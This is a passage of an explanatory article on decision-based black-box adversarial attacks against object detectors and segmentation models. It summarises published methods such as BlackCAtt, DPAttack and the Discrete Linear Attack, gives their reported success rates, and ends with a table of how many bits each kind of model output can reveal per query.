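To check whether an object has disappeared, the attacker compares the new boxes with the original one, commonly by dividing the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. If a box of 100 × 100 pixels shifts sideways by 20 pixels, the shared area is 8,000 pixels and the total is 12,000, a ratio of 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector has still found the object.

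Detectors are harder to attack than classifiers. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (2022) points out that when an attack suppresses one box, the detector may report another just beside it. A picture may also contain many objects, and the attacker has to deal with every box. The paper's attack changes rectangular patches around the objects' outlines, but it needs scores as well as boxes.

BlackCAtt, the attack in *Out-of-the-box* (2025), can work from class labels alone. It concentrates its changes on the pixels that cause a detection. In principle, an attacker can find these pixels using only labels, by covering parts of the picture and checking whether the detector still reports the object. BlackCAtt finds them once per image and reuses them for different goals. On YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, it succeeded at least 2.3 times as often as attacks that placed their changes without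 identifying these pixels, under the same limits on the size of the change. Faster R-CNN, another detector, was especially easy to trick into reporting extra objects.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* tests DPAttack, the sign-flipping attack that takes its starting direction from the image's frequencies, against Faster R-CNN. With at most 50 queries per image, it succeeded on 39.5% of images, compared with 17.0% for ADBA, which starts by raising every pixel value. A version of DPAttack that used only the frequency-based start reached 43.5%. Half of that version's successes took six queries or fewer, which leaves little time for a search, so they must be due mostly to the starting direction.

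### Segmentation returns a label for every pixel

A segmentation model labels each pixel of a picture, for example as road, car or person. In *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Chen, Shan and colleagues (2024) wanted to alter as many of these labels as possible while keeping the change to the picture within an ℓ∞ limit. They found that the usual strategy of starting with a large change and shrinking it doesn't work. In classification, a misclassified picture stays misclassified until it crosses the boundary, but in segmentation the pixels return to their correct labels gradually as the change shrinks. The attacker could set a cut-off, such as 90% of pixels wrong, as the boundary, but this would ignore most of the information in the model's output.

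These attacks on segmentation instead start from the original picture and use the labels to compute a score, the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which the attacker tries to lower. For each class, the attacker divides the number of pixels that have this class in both the reference labels and the prediction by the number that have it in either. The mIoU is the average of these ratios over all classes.

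The mIoU gives small classes as much weight as large ones. Suppose a picture has 90 road pixels and 10 person pixels. If the model labels 10 of the road pixels "person", 90% of the labels are still correct and the mIoU is 69%. If it instead labels all 10 person pixels "road", 90% of the labels are still correct, but the mIoU is only 45%. Chen, Shan and colleagues found that attacks guided by the mIoU did more damage than attacks guided by the share of correct pixels.

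A simple attack adds a little random noise to the whole picture and keeps it if the mIoU falls. This soon stops making progress, because new noise often restores pixels that earlier noise had changed. Their Discrete Linear Attack (DLA) avoids much of this interference in two stages:

1. For the first fifth of the queries, it covers the picture with horizontal or vertical lines. It raises or lowers each line by the full limit at random, and keeps the pattern with the lowest mIoU.
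2. It then flips the signs of the whole pattern, of each half, of each quarter and so on, and keeps every flip that lowers the mIoU further.

The second stage resembles RayS, but the lines make the search much smaller. A colour picture of 1,024 × 512 pixels has about 1.6 million values but only 512 rows. With 50 queries, DLA tries 10 line patterns and 40 flips, so the smallest part it flips is a thirty-second of the pattern.

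On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, 50 queries reduced the mIoU of the network PSPNet from 77.8% to 2.1%. Using the full limit accounts for part of this drop. In a separate comparison, small random noise reduced the mIoU to 48.8% after 50 queries, and full-limit noise reduced it to 33.6%. Neither lowered it much further by 200 queries, so the lines and the systematic flips seem to matter as well. Full-limit noise had a much smaller advantage on ADE20K, a more varied set of scenes. There, PSPNet's mIoU fell from 37.7% to 26.6% with small noise and to 23.5% with full-limit noise.

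DPAttack also works on SAM, a segmentation model that outlines objects without naming them. With 50 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 33.5% of images and ADBA on 4.5%. The version with only the frequency-based start reached 36.0%, again with a median of six queries. These rates can't be compared with DLA's results, which measure how much of the segmentation remains correct.

### How much each output reveals

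The number of possible answers limits how much an attacker can learn from one query. The table gives this limit in bits for a few typical outputs, assuming a 224 × 224 image for the last two.

| Output | Most it can reveal per query |
|---|---|
| Loan accepted or rejected | 1 bit |
| One of 1,000 image classes | 10 bits |
| One box with one of 80 classes | About 36 bits |
| One of 20 classes for every pixel | About 217,000 bits |

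The real amounts are much lower, especially for segmentation, because neighbouring pixels usually have the same label. Attacks also use only a fraction of the information they receive. DLA checks only whether the mIoU has reached a new low, so it uses one bit per query, like an untargeted attack on a classifier.

The bit of feedback DLA uses is more useful because the attacker can get it anywhere, not just near a single decision boundary. In segmentation, some pixels are nearly always close to their own decision boundaries, so even the first small change can show whether the attack is making progress. A lender that returns only "accepted" or "rejected" provides no such feedback. Object detection falls between these two cases, since a box may shift or shrink before it disappears.
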